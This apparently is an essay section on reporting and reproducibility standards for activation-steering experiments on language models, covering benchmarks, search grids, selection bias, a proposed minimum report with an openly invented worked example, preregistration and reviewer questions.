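A checklist helps only if authors follow it. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (Da Ros, Začiragić et al., 2026) examined 168 conference papers on search algorithms, many inspired by natural selection. The papers reported aggregate results consistently but parameter ranges much less reliably. Only three supplied enough material to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the authors.

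The group also had a language model complete the same checklist, and its answers matched the human assessment on 76.8% of the items in an average paper. A tool like this could flag missing details before submission, but someone would have to check its answers. None of this evidence comes from steering papers, where reporting may be better or worse.

### What shared benchmarks and tools standardise

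A benchmark gives every team the same prompts and scoring rules. AxBench, which covers 500 concepts, rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expresses the concept, whether it addresses the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. An answer that just repeats target words therefore can't score well. AxBench doesn't measure side effects such as lost knowledge or weaker safety.

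In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added tests of mathematics, knowledge, safety, bias and other languages. They compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and plotted the target effect against the side effects at each strength. Readers can use these plots to compare methods at the same level of side effects rather than at one chosen coefficient. No activation steering method had a stronger target effect than their main prompting baseline without more side effects.

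For other tests that required a single strength per method, Yang and colleagues chose it on the evaluation prompts and acknowledge that this may make the results look too good. When a method steered only one layer, they used layer 20 in both models to match published methods trained at that layer. Layer 20 is at a fractional depth of 0.80 in the 26-layer model and 0.49 in the 42-layer model, so differences in results between the two models may partly reflect steering depth.

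Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) also standardised the search in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl. They steered refusal, bias or hallucination and measured the effect on other behaviours. For each method, they searched every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth, with whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. They discarded settings that changed the output on ordinary prompts too much (an average KL divergence above 0.1), then kept the remaining setting with the best validation score.

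Removing the KL limit increased steering's effects on refusal and hallucination, but it often more than doubled the changes in other behaviours. Two papers could therefore use the same method, model and grid but get very different results because their selection rules differ.

Using the same grid also doesn't guarantee an equal search. Two of the five methods remove a direction from the activations instead of adding one, so they have no coefficient to tune. In a 32-layer model, the rule would give these two methods about nine candidates each and the others about 54 each with nonzero coefficients. The coefficient limit of 3 is in raw units, so the relative doses may differ between methods.

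*FaithSteer-BENCH* tests one setting under changed conditions without retuning it. This is a good test of a setting that a team plans to deploy, but it doesn't show whether nearby settings would also have worked.

Software can make the intervention easier to report. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from IBM in which users specify the layer, the multiplier, the tokens to steer and whether to normalise the vector. Users can also define a sweep and repeat each generation. Publishing these specifications would answer many questions about a study, but readers won't know about discarded sweeps unless the team publishes those too.

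Searches found no published reporting standard specific to activation steering.

### A minimum report

The following list is a proposal. It combines items from the general checklists with the problems that steering experiments have run into.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, number of layers, and whether numbering starts at 0 or 1 | Another team could otherwise steer the neighbouring layer |
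| Where the team read the activations, and which layers and tokens received the vector | The same examples can produce vectors that work well or badly, depending on the token |
| Length and normalisation of the vector, α, and relative dose | The same α can be weak at one layer and destructive at another |
| Sources, templates and numbers of construction and evaluation prompts | These determine how noisy the vector is and which prompts the claim covers |
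| Every level tried, the total number of settings, and the selection rule | Readers can't judge the possible selection bias without them |
| Tuning budget for each baseline | A poorly tuned baseline makes the new method look better |
| Judge, its instructions, and the fluency rule | Broken text can raise or lower the score |
| Selection and confirmation scores, side by side | A large drop suggests that the selection score was inflated |
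| Uncertainty over prompts | Repeated runs on the same prompts don't show how the result would change with new ones |
| Side effects, including on behaviours close to the target | General benchmarks can miss them |
| Failed and excluded runs, with reasons | Leaving them out can reverse a result |

Naming the method isn't enough to describe the intervention. Siu and colleagues' DIM method finds the difference in means and removes that direction from the activations at every layer, whereas the DiffMean method in the comparison by Yang's group adds the difference.

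Some papers do parts of this well. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) specifies that layer numbers start at zero, that layer ranges include both ends, and that steering applies while the model reads the prompt and during the next three decoding steps. It uses a coefficient of 3 in every model but steers two to four layers depending on the model, so equal coefficients don't mean equally strong steering.

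Herbster and colleagues list the number of layers they swept, every coefficient, the judge model and the number of test prompts. A reader can calculate from their table that ordinary steering had 400 possible settings in Llama-3.3-70B and each of the two adaptive methods had 560.

### A completed example

Suppose the team in the example had reported only "layer 15, α = 4, 28-point gain". This could accurately describe its study, because layer 14 is the fifteenth layer when numbering starts at zero, and the 27.5-point gain predicted from the selection data rounds up to 28. The table gives the full report, with some further invented details.

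| Item | Full report | What the one-line report leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | Named release with 32 layers, numbered from 0; layer 14 | Which model, and whether to steer layer 14 or 15 |
| Reading and adding | Read at the last prompt token; added at every generated token | Which tokens to use for either step |
| Strength | Difference in means, not normalised, length 2.85; mean activation length 60; α = +4; η = 0.19 | Whether α = 4 is weak or strong |
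| Prompts | 250 construction pairs, 200 selection questions, 400 confirmation questions, one template | How many prompts there were, and of what kind |
| Search | 22 settings, as listed below; highest predicted gain at layer 14 within a 3-point capability limit | Whether the team tried one setting or hundreds |
| Baselines | Unsteered model only; no claim to beat other methods | What the gain is relative to |
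| Scoring | Judge version and instructions published; at most 10% incoherent answers, all counted as failures | Whether broken answers raised the score |
| Selection and confirmation | Predicted gain of 27.5 points from selection data; measured gain of 25 on new questions (30% to 55%) | Which of these the 28 points represents |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 20 to 30 points, covering questions but not templates or construction sets | How precise the gain is |
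| Side effects | Mathematics down 1.9 points, lower bound −3.4; the 3-point limit was not confirmed | Whether anything got worse |
| Failures | Two pilot settings at a dose of 0.40 gave broken text; no answers excluded | Whether the team left out bad results |

The 22 settings consist of two in the pilot, eight in the factorial experiment, nine in the response-surface experiment, and three doses that the team tested only for capability. The three repeated runs at the centre count as one setting, but the report should still include all three.

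The uncertainty row matters to another team that plans to use a different template. If templates vary as much as in the earlier example, where their variance was 9, the standard error for a new template is √(2.6² + 9), or about 4.0 points, which widens the interval to about 17 to 33 points. Readers can tell that the reported interval is too narrow for a new template because the team states that it used only one.

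### Showing the whole grid

A team should also publish a heat map of its grid, with the gain printed in each cell. Untested and broken settings need different marks, because readers may otherwise assume that both had no effect. For vectors built from 250 pairs, the map would contain these values:

| Layer | η = 0.08 | η = 0.12 | η = 0.20 | η = 0.28 | η = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Not tested | 8.5 | 23 | 22.5 | Not tested |
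| 12 | 6 | Not tested | 26 | Not tested | Broken |
| 14 | Not tested | 19 | 28 | 25 | Not tested |
| 18 | Not tested | 21.5 | 25 | 19.5 | Not tested |
| 22 | 8 | Not tested | 4 | Not tested | Broken |

At a dose of 0.20, the gain is at least 23 points at every tested layer from 10 to 18, but only 4 points at layer 22. A reader can see that steering doesn't require using exactly layer 14, and that the team doesn't know where between layers 18 and 22 the gain drops. The four vectors built from 40 pairs need a second map.

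The team should also summarise the usable range in a sentence. At layer 14, the fitted gain is at least 20 points for doses from about 0.13 to 0.28, the highest dose tested there. On the selection data, 0.19 was the highest dose that stayed within the capability limit, so doses from about 0.13 to 0.19 met both requirements. The confirmation test did not confirm the upper end of that range.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports, for each behaviour, the widest range of coefficients in which every sampled answer passes checks for perplexity and repetition. In Gemma-3-4B, the limits varied from ±0.008 to ±0.06 across behaviours. These ranges show where the text stays fluent, but readers also need to know where steering has a useful effect.

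If every answer must pass, the range also depends on how many answers the team samples. If 1% of answers break at some coefficient, the chance that all of them pass is 61% with 50 answers and under 1% with 500. Limiting the share of broken answers instead avoids most of this problem.

### Preregistration

To preregister a study, a team deposits its plan in a public, time-stamped record before collecting data. Readers can then check whether the team changed its measure, fluency rule or definition of success after seeing the results. They can also see which predictions failed, as they can with the predictions Pinto recorded.

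The main drawback of registering a plan is lost flexibility. If the pilot was too small, the registered grid may contain mostly broken settings. A strict threshold can also turn a promising result into a formal failure, as in SteerCheck's frozen comparison with sign-randomized vectors. A team can change its plan, but it then has to explain the change and treat the new analysis as exploratory.

For most steering studies, the best time to register the plan is after choosing the setting and before running the confirmation test. The team can explore freely until then, and the plan can be short, since it only needs to identify the setting, the vector, the confirmation questions, the judge and the rules for passing.

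Registration is weaker evidence in steering than in a clinical trial because steering experiments are so quick to run. At the speed Robertson's group reported for a 27-billion-parameter model, the team could generate and judge its 800 confirmation answers in about 36 minutes. A dishonest team could run the test first and then register a plan that matched the result. It couldn't do this if someone else wrote the confirmation questions and released them only after registration.

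### The burden on exploratory work

Researchers who are trying out an idea may object that a fixed standard would slow them down. They often don't know which behaviour, layer or measure will be interesting, so they might miss unexpected effects if they had to commit to a plan first. Some items also require more experiments, and a small team may not have the resources for a confirmation set or several templates.

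These are good reasons not to require preregistration for exploratory work, but researchers still need to disclose their search. They could do this in one sentence, such as "We tried about 60 settings on 20 prompts, chose the best by reading the answers, and did not run a confirmation test." Readers can then treat the result as a lead to follow up. A script that runs the sweep can also save every setting and score.

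An exploratory paper can mark items as "not measured", as long as it limits its claims accordingly. It can show that a setting produced striking examples, but it shouldn't claim a 28-point gain on new prompts. Similarly, under IJCAI's guidelines, a low reproducibility score doesn't necessarily rule out an otherwise acceptable paper with a very interesting idea. NeurIPS reviewers also assess each submission according to the type of contribution its authors selected.

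### Five questions for a reviewer

1. How many settings did the team try, and does the headline result come from questions that played no part in choosing among them?
2. Could another team reproduce the intervention from the paper, including the layer numbering, the steered tokens and the relative dose?
3. Did each baseline get a comparable search, and did the team extend any search whose best setting was at the edge of its range?
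4. Does the uncertainty interval cover new questions, new templates and new construction sets, or only new random seeds?
5. How did the team score broken answers, and which other behaviours did it test for damage?
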